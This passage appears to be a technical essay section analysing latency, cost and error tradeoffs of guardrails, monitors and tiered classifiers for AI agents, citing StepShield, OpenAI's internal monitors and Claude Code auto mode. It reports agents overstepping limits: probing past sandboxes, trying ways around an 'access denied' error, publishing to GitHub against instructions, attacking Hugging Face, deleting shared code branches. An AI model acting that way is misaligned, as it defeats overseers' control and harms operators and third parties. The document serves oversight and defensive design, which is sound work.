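The concern about delay is justified. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the guardrail produces its first token in under a second, but it generates an analysis before its judgement, so the user waits for the whole text. The text averaged 305 to 493 tokens, depending on the model and the benchmark. At the measured generation speeds, a verdict took about 5 seconds with the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 8 to 10 seconds with the 4-billion-parameter model. One such check would add only 3 to 7% to the billing agent's run,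 but forty would add three to seven minutes.

The guardrail reduced the number of unsafe replies on all three benchmarks, though not always by much.

| Benchmark | Cases | Unsafe replies with no guardrail | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.5, smaller model | AgentDoG 1.5, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 16 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard | 260 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench | 35 | 33 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

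Llama Guard 3, which took less than 0.15 seconds per verdict, did about as well as the larger AgentDoG model on two of the benchmarks. It did not help on AgentHazard, where the unsafe replies leaked hidden instructions and other internal information. The comparison doesn't report how many harmless replies each guardrail blocked while reducing unsafe ones.

The choice of test cases matters more than the scores. Liu and colleagues included only cases where they thought blocking the final reply could prevent the harm. They kept just 35 cases from CIK-Bench because many of its attacks do their damage earlier, through tools. Some of the included cases are still questionable. ClawSafety counts a reply as unsafe if it indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action. If the agent has already moved the money, blocking the reply keeps the user from reading about the transfer but doesn't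 reverse it.

In the billing example, a check on the final reply could still catch a leaked password, but it would come too late for all four actions that are hard to undo. For those actions the check is asynchronous and can only prompt someone to repair the damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend also checking selected tool calls, restricting permissions and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, which is close to holding the billing agent's four actions.

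### Changes between approval and execution

A correct verdict can be out of date by the time the action starts. Suppose the billing agent asks to run a script that deletes records more than ten years old, and a reviewer reads the script and approves it. Before the script runs, a colleague changes the limit in it to one year. The agent runs the same command that the reviewer approved, but the script now deletes nine more years of records.

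Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It has long been known in operating systems, but a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it for AI agents. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack. In 56 of them, the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts on the assumption that it hasn't changed. An error is possible in each of these tasks, but how often one occurs depends on how often someone else makes a change between the reading and the action.

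In the Slack tasks, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong reduced this to 0.07 seconds by combining the calls into one tool, so that the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. But with the calls combined, a guardrail can no longer judge the second call in light of the first result.

A slow blocking check makes the gap longer. If colleagues edit the deletion script once an hour on average, at random times, the chance of an edit is about 0.1% during a 4-second check and 63% during a one-hour wait for human approval. Saving the tool call while approval is pending, as *Agent-First Tool API* proposes, keeps the arguments from changing, but the file they refer to can still change.

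The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact action and the facts that justified it, then check both again just before execution. OpenClaw does this for some shell commands. An approval covers the exact command, its arguments and the folder it runs in, and OpenClaw also tries to identify one local file the command depends on. If that file changes after the approval, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. Its documentation calls this protection best-effort, and a script that loads a second file could still behave differently from what the reviewer saw.

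Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, describes a more general version. When the system approves an action, it issues a code:

τ = MAC_k(canon(a) ‖ canon(π(z)) ‖ n)

Here a is the action with all its arguments, z is the state of the system at the time of approval, and π selects the facts on which the approval depends, such as who has authority and which policy applies. The function canon puts these into a standard form, n is a number that the system uses only once, and ‖ joins the parts. MAC_k is a message authentication code, a short value computed with a secret key k. If any part changes, the code no longer matches. Just before execution, a trusted component outside the agent reads the current state and verifies the code against it. It also confirms that nobody has withdrawn the permission and that n is unused. If these checks pass, it runs the action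 and marks n as used, so the same approval can't authorize a second payment.

Shu tested this on 10,302 tool calls from a benchmark, with simulated changes between approval and execution. In 4,403 cases, the change should have cancelled the approval. A system that checked only at the time of approval ran all of these calls. Tying the approval to the action alone still let through 60.5% of them, and tying it to the state alone let through 39.0%. Tying it to both blocked all of them and still allowed all 5,899 valid actions. Because the changes were simulated, the perfect score mainly confirms that the method detects the kinds of change it was built to detect.

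The added delay is small. Issuing and verifying the code took a median of 87 microseconds, or 21 milliseconds with a permanent record of used approvals. Even the slower version would add less than a tenth of a second to the billing agent's run if it covered only the four held actions.

Deciding which facts to include is harder. Shu's method let through 25% of a broader set of 2,560 attacks from another research group, because those attacks changed facts that the code didn't cover. An earlier version included too much and refused valid actions, because it required an internal identifier to stay the same even though the system sometimes replaced it without changing anyone's permissions.

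An approval that covers too much data may have to be repeated many times. Suppose the approval for the billing agent's database change covered the entire shared database, so that any change there voided it, and other employees changed a record once a second on average. Fewer than 2% of approvals would still be valid after a 4-second check. An approval that covers only the records the agent is about to change would usually remain valid, but it would also remain valid if a relevant record elsewhere in the database changed.

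## Checks whose verdict comes after the action

An operator can remove the wait altogether by letting every action take effect immediately and checking it afterwards. With an asynchronous check like this, the billing agent's run takes 160 seconds however slow the check is. But a harmful action stays in effect until someone reacts to the verdict.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between an action taking effect and the moment a bad verdict can stop or undo it:

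W = d + r

Here d is the checking delay, from the effect to the verdict, and r is the response time, from the verdict until a person or program stops the agent or reverses the effect. If the agent takes λ harmful actions per second on average while the problem lasts, the expected number during the window is λW, not counting the action that led to the bad verdict.

Suppose the billing agent mistakes the shared database for a test copy early in its run and makes a harmful change every 20 seconds on average. The reasoning check takes 4 seconds. If a program stops the agent 1 second after a bad verdict, the window is 5 seconds, in which the agent makes an average of 0.25 more harmful changes. If an engineer has to stop it and takes two minutes to react, the window is 124 seconds and the average is 6.2. Replacing the reasoning check with the fast one would only lower the average to 6.0, so the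 speed of the check hardly matters when a person has to respond.

Queues slow the agent when checks are blocking, but here they lengthen d instead. With the 20-second mean wait from the earlier queueing example, the billing agent would complete five more actions before the check of the first action started.

If the review comes 30 minutes after the run ends, all 40 actions are already done. The first has been in effect for almost 33 minutes, and stopping the agent no longer prevents any of them. The formula also covers only the harm that the check detects. An action that it misses stays in effect until someone notices by other means, which can take much longer. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI attributed the activity to its agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended.

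### What the delay buys

An asynchronous check can be more thorough than one the agent must wait for. A review at the end of a run, like AgentDoG's check of the final reply, can recognize harm that only becomes apparent over several steps. It can also use a stronger, slower model, because even a one-minute review doesn't lengthen the billing agent's run.

A single review also involves less reading. Forty checks that each read the whole trajectory so far have to read 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 actions' worth of text, compared with 40 for one review at the end. (Model servers can reuse some of their work on repeated text, which narrows the gap.)

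None of this makes a harmful effect easier to reverse, so the billing agent's four hard-to-undo actions should still wait for a blocking check. Even an ordinary mistake gets harder to fix over time, because the agent's later actions build on it.

### Reviewing finished runs

OpenAI checks its own coding agents after they finish. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as of March. The agents can reach some of the company's internal systems and inspect the code behind its safeguards. The monitor, which runs on OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). The monitor assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and suspicious cases go to human reviewers.

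Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. None reached the highest severity level, which is for cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000, or fewer than one in 10,000, reached the moderate level, and many of those were tests by OpenAI's staff. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and others that nobody had reported.

These figures are good evidence that the monitor finds real problems, but weak evidence about its recall. Employees report only what they notice, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses something in real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI notes that this test is easier than real deployments in several respects. Less than 0.1% of traffic is outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in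 custom or local setups. With tens of millions of runs, that could still mean tens of thousands of unmonitored runs, many more than the number of moderate alerts.

A late verdict can also prevent harm in future runs. IT Brief UK describes an agent that met an "access denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them. In the formula, the review came too late to shorten W for that run, but it lowered λ for later ones.

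OpenAI still regards the delay as a weakness. It says a faster monitor would be more valuable for security and could eventually allow checks before actions. A false alarm now takes up some of a reviewer's time, but in a blocking check it would also stop an employee's work.

### Stopping a run partway

Reviewing an agent's work only at the end is of little use when the agent runs for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed for very long tasks. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying to get past them. OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time, and some sequences of acceptable-looking steps led to outcomes nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and built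 a new monitor before restoring limited access.

OpenAI's new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it grows. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. If a run lasted 24 hours and was reviewed 30 minutes after it ended, the first action would stay in effect for more than a day. A monitor that recognized the problem at once and paused the run within a minute would shorten that to a minute. OpenAI doesn't state how long its monitor takes, so the actual time is unknown.

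Automatic pausing removes most of the response time, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. If a session pauses in the evening and the user returns in the morning, the agent does no work overnight. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Leaving the decision to the user is also risky, because the user wants the task finished and may approve something a security team would not.

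To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behavior in the replays. At least one of the severity ratings seems generous, because the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. An exposure window matters because of what an action could do before someone intervenes, so the timeout shouldn't count in the monitor's favor.

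### How soon a monitor recognizes harm

So far, d has been the time a monitor takes to process a harmful action. But a monitor may also process such an action without flagging it, then raise an alarm only several actions later. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in steps.

Felicia and colleagues built a collection of 9,429 synthetic trajectories of coding agents, each 3 to 20 steps long. The harmful ones fall into six categories: leaking data, gaining unauthorized permissions, misusing computing resources, tampering with software dependencies, destroying data, and installing hidden access for later use. Each harmful run has a label marking the first step that breaks the rules. To create the trajectories, the researchers catalogued 127 incident patterns from their own work and public databases, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write matching pairs of harmful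 and harmless runs. People with security experience reviewed the results, though the appendix indicates that they read only the runs that an automatic check had flagged and a fifth of the rest.

Let s_r be the first harmful step and s_d the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm. The benchmark has three measures of timing:

- The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + k. The default for k is 3 steps.
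- The intervention gap is the average of s_d − s_r over the detected harmful runs. A negative gap means that the monitor tended to raise the alarm before anything harmful had happened.
- Tokens saved is the number of tokens from s_d to the end of the run, divided by the number from s_r to the end. The average covers only runs in which the alarm came at or after the first harmful step.

For example, if the billing agent goes wrong at action 10 and the monitor raises an alarm at action 12, the gap is 2 and the detection counts as early. If all actions are equally long, the monitor saves 29 of the 31 remaining actions, or 94% of the tokens. But if action 10 deleted the old records, the alarm came too late. The measures give every action the same weight, so they work best for harm that accumulates, such as a gradual leak of data.

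The monitors evaluated each proposed step before it ran and had access only to that step and earlier ones. An asynchronous monitor would do worse because the agent keeps working during the exposure window. The billing agent takes 12 seconds to complete three steps, so a monitor that detected every harmful action immediately but took 15 seconds to stop the agent would still miss the deadline.

Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs, made from incident patterns they had not used to develop the monitors. StaticGuard searches for 847 text patterns associated with security problems. ConstraintGuard enforces 23 categories of rules about files, networks, processes and data. LLMJudge uses GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each step. HybridGuard applies StaticGuard first and sends only uncertain steps to LLMJudge. The last column below multiplies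 recall by the early intervention rate to give the share of all harmful runs that the monitor caught early.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Mean gap in steps | Tokens saved | Harmful runs caught early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 78.9% | 20% |
| ConstraintGuard | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 | too few cases | 2% |
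| LLMJudge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 91.2% | 85% |
| HybridGuard | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 87.5% | 30% |

StaticGuard's timing was no better than chance, although its recall looks respectable. A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 0.24. Most of StaticGuard's alarms came from harmless code that matched a pattern, and some of those runs later turned harmful for unrelated reasons.

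Felicia and colleagues' results are a good argument against using a generic list of suspicious commands to detect when an agent goes wrong. Their conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight goes further than their evidence. The patterns they tested were general signs of trouble, whereas a rule such as "pay only these recipients" specifies exactly what an agent may do. Such a rule stopped every forbidden payment in *APort Vault*.

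LLMJudge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. Its recall fell from 95% to 62%, and its false positive rate rose from 5.6% to 36.4%. Its early intervention rate was 0.59, so it caught only about 37% of harmful runs early. StaticGuard's false positive rate on this set was lower, at 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the larger set's harmless runs, which came from the same templates as the detection patterns and were therefore unusually easy for StaticGuard and unusually hard for LLMJudge. But this doesn't explain why LLMJudge missed so many more of the harmful runs. How often a language-model judge intervenes early probably depends heavily on how the test cases were written.

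In the larger set, giving LLMJudge more context or asking it to reason first did not help much. Its early intervention rate was 0.52 when it read only the current step, 0.59 with the five preceding steps and 0.55 with the whole trajectory so far. Reasoning before the verdict raised the rate only from 0.59 to 0.61 and nearly tripled the delay, from 320 to 890 milliseconds. However, these runs had at most 20 steps, so the benchmark can't represent the runs in which OpenAI's problem with sequences of actions arose, which can last for days. Even within the benchmark, longer runs were harder for every monitor. LLMJudge's rate fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20.

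A more expensive model made little difference either. On the 216 runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini, caught 86% of harmful runs early, compared with 85% for the smaller model. OpenAI's o4-mini had a lower recall of 88%, but it flagged only 0.9% of harmless runs, and 97% of its detections were early. It is probably the best choice for a monitor that alerts people, since each false alarm takes up someone's time.

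The type of harm mattered more. LLMJudge was early in every detected case of destroyed data, misused resources and tampered dependencies, but in only 78% of data leaks and 72% of cases where an agent gained unauthorized permissions. Each category had only about 18 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The weak result for leaks is still a concern for asynchronous checks, because nobody can recall leaked information.

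### False alarms and the price of monitoring

A false positive rate of 5.6% per run is high for a system that watches many agents. In StepShield's full test set, 8.1% of runs are harmful, and at that rate about 60% of LLMJudge's alarms would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 60 would be correct. With a 5.6% false positive rate, ten million harmless runs would produce 560,000 false alarms. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of runs, so it must be much more selective about what it escalates. Greater selectivity keeps the reviewers' workload manageable but usually lowers recall, which OpenAI can't yet measure.

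LLMJudge would probably raise more false alarms over the billing agent's 40 actions than over a StepShield run, which averages 12.7 steps. If false alarms were independent from step to step, LLMJudge would flag about one in six harmless 40-action runs.

Felicia and colleagues also estimate the cost of monitoring. They treat the fixed rules as free and price a call to GPT-4.1-mini at $0.0003 per step. If α is the share of steps that the rules pass on to the model, the cost per step is:

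C = α × $0.0003

StaticGuard gives each step a confidence score between 0 and 1. HybridGuard accepts StaticGuard's verdict if the score is at least 0.80 or at most 0.40, and consults the model for anything in between. The rules settled 74.2% of steps, so the share sent to the model, α, was 25.8%, and the cost of 1,000 steps fell from $0.30 to about $0.08. When Felicia and colleagues varied the proportion of harmful runs from 1% to 20%, α rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

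They project savings of at least $74 million over five years for an industry that starts with about 900,000 monitored agents. That is about $8 per agent in the first year. For the billing agent, the hybrid design would save a little under one cent per run.

In exchange, the share of harmful runs caught early falls from 85% to 30%, because the rules settle many steps wrongly before the model can read them. The extra false alarms alone would cost more than the cheaper checking saves, which is about 0.3 cents on a run of average length. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends one minute on each alarm, false alarms cost 22 cents per harmless run with HybridGuard and less than 3 cents with LLMJudge. A tiered check can do much better if its first tier is more accurate, but the 74.2% figure is not evidence that fixed rules can safely settle three-quarters of an agent's actions.

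### Text released before its check is complete

The same choice arises with chatbots. Most services stream a reply, sending it to the user piece by piece while the model is still writing. A guardrail can hold each piece until it has checked it, or let the text through and check it afterward.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers both blocking and asynchronous checks for the models on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode collects and scans one or more pieces of the reply before the user receives them. In asynchronous mode, the user gets each piece immediately while the scan runs in the background. Once the guardrail finds inappropriate content, it blocks the pieces that follow, but the user has already received the earlier ones. AWS does not support masking sensitive information in this mode. Masking has to replace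 details such as account numbers before the user sees them.

Microsoft has a similar option for OpenAI's models on Azure and limits the exposure window. Microsoft's *Content filtering* guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the stream then stops. That is roughly 250 tokens, which would take almost 6 seconds to write at the speed of about 44 tokens a second that Yang and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model. A limit in characters is more useful here than one in seconds because it fixes how much a reader can see however fast the model writes, though 1,000 characters is still enough for a password or a full set of card details.

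Microsoft originally required customers to apply for this option. Its *Content streaming* shows that by 2026 anyone could turn it on. Microsoft recommends it for internal development tools and creative writing, where low delay is critical and the application can remove text after displaying it. For chatbots in regulated industries, it recommends the default. The option makes the customer responsible for having its application hide the flagged passage when the signal arrives, which doesn't help if the user has already read or copied it.

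An agent's text needs different treatment when it triggers a tool call than when someone only reads it. Microsoft's filter reports how far through the text it has checked. A program running an agent could use such a marker to show the agent's explanations immediately but start a tool only after the check had covered the entire call, which would make the check blocking for tool calls alone.

### Undoing what the agent did

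When a check rejects an action the agent has already taken, the outcome depends on whether the operator prepared a way to undo it. One option is a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state that the operator can restore. If the operator takes a snapshot of the billing database and the old records before the run, restoring it brings back everything the agent deleted or changed there. The snapshot needs separate credentials so that the agent can't delete it.

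Restoring a snapshot also erases the changes other people have made since it was taken. If other employees change a record in the database once a second, a restoration 30 minutes after the run would erase nearly 2,000 of their changes. The operator can instead restore just the records the agent changed, but by then someone may have acted on the wrong values. For example, correcting an invoice doesn't refund a customer who has already paid the wrong amount. Snapshots also don't cover systems that belong to someone else.

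Staged changes limit the damage by taking effect late or gradually. A storage system can keep a deleted folder for 30 days, a mail server can hold an email for an hour, and a company can give a new version of its software to 1% of customers before the rest. Unlike a parallel check, a staged change goes ahead when the delay ends, even if no verdict has arrived. The delay therefore has to be longer than the time it takes for the verdict to arrive and for someone to act on it. If the review arrives 30 minutes after the run, holding the email for an hour gives someone about half an hour to cancel it, but a ten-minute hold would end before the review arrived.

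Releasing the billing software gradually reduces the number of customers affected by a fault. If the company has 10,000 customers, a faulty version would reach 100 of them in the first stage. But a fault that appears only when the company sends its monthly invoices could pass unnoticed through every stage of a week-long rollout.

When an action cannot be reversed, the operator can take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one. For example, the company can refund a wrong payment or send a second email that corrects the first. This may not restore the customer's trust, even if it corrects the accounts, and it may fail for reasons outside the company's control, such as a closed bank account. The order of repairs can also matter. If the new software depends on the agent's change to the database, the operator has to withdraw the software before reversing the change, or the billing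 system will break again.

Compensation works worst when an agent has disclosed information. During an evaluation at OpenAI, the long-horizon model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. After an hour the model found a weakness in its sandbox and published its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This disclosure did little harm, but others can't be undone. The company could replace a password that the billing agent published, but it could not make a customer's payment history private again.

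## Tiered checks: a cheap screen and a costly second look

Because some harm can't be undone, an operator may want a verdict before every action without waiting for a slow check each time. A tiered check runs a fast first check, or screen, on every action and sends only the actions it flags to a slower second check. For the billing agent, the 0.05-second check could screen all 40 actions, and the 4-second reasoning check could review the few it flags.

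### The arithmetic of two tiers

If the screen costs c₁ per case, the second check costs c₂, and the screen escalates a share α of the cases, the average cost per case is:

C = c₁ + αc₂

The second check can be expensive or slow. If the screen escalates 5% of the billing agent's 40 actions, screening adds 2 seconds, at 0.05 seconds per action, and the two reasoning checks add 8 seconds. The run takes 170 seconds, compared with 320 when every action waits for the reasoning check.

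A screen saves something only if c₁ + αc₂ is less than c₂, so the share of cases it settles, 1 − α, must exceed c₁/c₂. In the example that ratio is 1.25%, so almost any screen would save time. In other systems the ratio can be much higher. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, put a small commercial decision model in front of a language model that reviewed requests for safety. The screen cleared about a third of the requests, and Li first calculated a saving of 23.9%, but that figure left out the screen's own cost, about 20% of the reviewer's. Including it reduced the saving to 4.3%, and at a stricter threshold the two tiers cost 4.7% more than the reviewer alone. The cleared requests still went through faster, in about 0.3 seconds instead of several.

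The break-even condition works only for two tiers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a counterexample with three tiers, which cost 1, 2 and 100 units per case. The first tier settles only 10% of cases, short of the 50% that the condition requires, yet keeping it lowers the average cost from 22 units to 12.8. Without it, the second tier would pass those cases to the third because it can't settle them.

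In the simplest design, the system blocks an action only if both checks flag it. Its recall is r₁ × r₂, where r₁ is the screen's recall and r₂ is the second check's recall on the harmful cases that the screen escalates. With r₁ = 0.95 and r₂ = 0.90, the system's recall is 0.855. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the screen clears 50 and the second check clears another 95. The design is attractive because false positive rates also multiply. If the screen flags 5% of harmless actions and the second check upholds a tenth of those flags, the system blocks only 0.5% of harmless actions.

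The value of r₂ can't come from a general benchmark, because the cases that reach a later check differ from the average case. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the first check is the model's own refusal. Llama Guard 3 caught 30% of harmful requests on average across 24 benchmarks, but only about 5% of 105 harmful requests that the model had answered. The wording of those 105 requests may explain part of the difference.

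The escalation rate depends on how many actions are harmful. If that share is π and the screen's false positive rate is f₁, then:

α = πr₁ + (1 − π)f₁

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the screen's false positive rate, f₁, is 5%, only about 2% of escalated actions are harmful, so the false positive rate largely determines how often the second check runs. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a monitor's budget as the share of harmless traffic it may flag.

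Lowering the screen's threshold raises overall recall, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the screen now catches 99% of harmful actions and escalates 20% of all actions, while r₂ stays the same. Overall recall rises from 0.855 to 0.891, and the added delay rises from 10 seconds to 34. Even if the screen caught every harmful action, overall recall couldn't exceed the second check's 0.90.

### Claude Code's auto mode

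Claude Code's auto mode, built by Anthropic, uses a tiered check in place of a human approver. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many stopped paying close attention. The company had also logged incidents in which the agent took too much initiative, such as deleting shared branches of code or trying to alter a production database. In auto mode, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 approves or blocks the agent's actions.

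Claude Code allows file reads and searches without calling the classifier because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder because users can review and reverse them. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It would check the billing agent's test runs but not the edits to its private copy of the code. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because such a rule would exempt the most dangerous commands from the check.

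A separate probe screens the results of tool calls for injected instructions, meaning text in a file or web page intended to redirect the agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning instead of blocking the result. The agent is instructed to distrust the content and return to the user's request.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Like XBOW's check, it does not read the agent's explanations. It also doesn't read the tool results, because injected instructions would appear there. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the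 job's number or invented it.

The classifier works in two stages. The first stage outputs a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same text, but its final instruction asks for careful reasoning. Since nearly all the text is identical, the server can reuse the first stage's processing, so the second stage needs little computation beyond generating its reasoning.

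After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. When the agent delegates work to another agent, the classifier checks the assignment beforehand, because the second agent would treat it as coming from the user. The classifier also checks the second agent's record of actions when the work comes back.

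Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions. The last column follows by division from the two before it.

| Test set | Cases | Error rate, first stage alone | Error rate, both stages | Second stage on escalated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked | upholds 5% of false alarms |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | catches 89% |
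| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | catches 96% |

The second stage makes the system usable by reducing false alarms. If all 40 of the billing agent's actions went to the classifier and errors were independent, the first stage alone would wrongly block at least one action in 97% of harmless runs. With both stages, that would fall to 15%, and after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again. But the second stage also lets through about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first stage caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labeled the action as dangerous but wrongly labeled it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

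The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones. The 0.4% is statistically much more certain, but it describes only the work of Anthropic's own staff.

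### Comparing auto mode with human approvers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares auto mode with people. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

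The study probably exaggerates the gap. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for either side, and it doesn't state how many different commands the 1,053 sessions used. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% represents far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the comparison. Still, the drop in refusals over a session suggests that habit is a real problem, and fatigue doesn't affect a classifier. It's fair to conclude that auto mode works better than inattentive approval. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include most of the billing agent's four hard-to-undo actions.

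Data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because a model did the grading and users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

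Two outside organizations also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though this figure includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on.

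The other evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, tested injected instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models without it.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November 2026, while automated scripts still started in manual mode.

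### A probe as the screen

When few cases reach the second check, most of the compute still used for checking goes to the screen. Anthropic encountered this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which block conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after the constitution, a set of written rules that Anthropic uses to generate their training data. They check chatbot conversations rather than an agent's actions, but the same pattern of compute use applies to both.

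Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and an updated version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The updated version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. It still required 23.7% more computation, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

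In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced this pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier as a screen, which used about a third as much compute per conversation as the larger one and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to it. Relative to running the large classifier on all traffic, screening took 33% as much compute and second looks took 10%, so screening made up about 77% of the total.

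The final version screens traffic with a probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system judged each escalated conversation by a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The table compares the designs, with the compute used by the earlier pair of classifiers set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts to defeat it |
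|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Tiers account for only part of the saving. When Cunningham and colleagues added the small classifier, the cost fell by a factor of 5.4, but a more efficient version of the large classifier accounted for a factor of 3 by itself, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for the screen. The probe then reduced the cost by another factor of 8. Anthropic puts the final overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

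The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the first version's 0.38%, an 87% drop. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final system refused more than the two designs before it. The security ranking is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.028 per 1,000, higher than the oldest design's measured rate. Nobody found a single method that worked on all eight test questions in more than 1,700 hours, which is better evidence of the final system's security.

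### Letting the screen decide clear cases

The screen in auto mode can't block anything by itself. Google's probes for Gemini, which look for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, can flag a prompt without a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sets two thresholds for the probe's score. The system accepts the prompt if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and consults a language model only if the score is in between.

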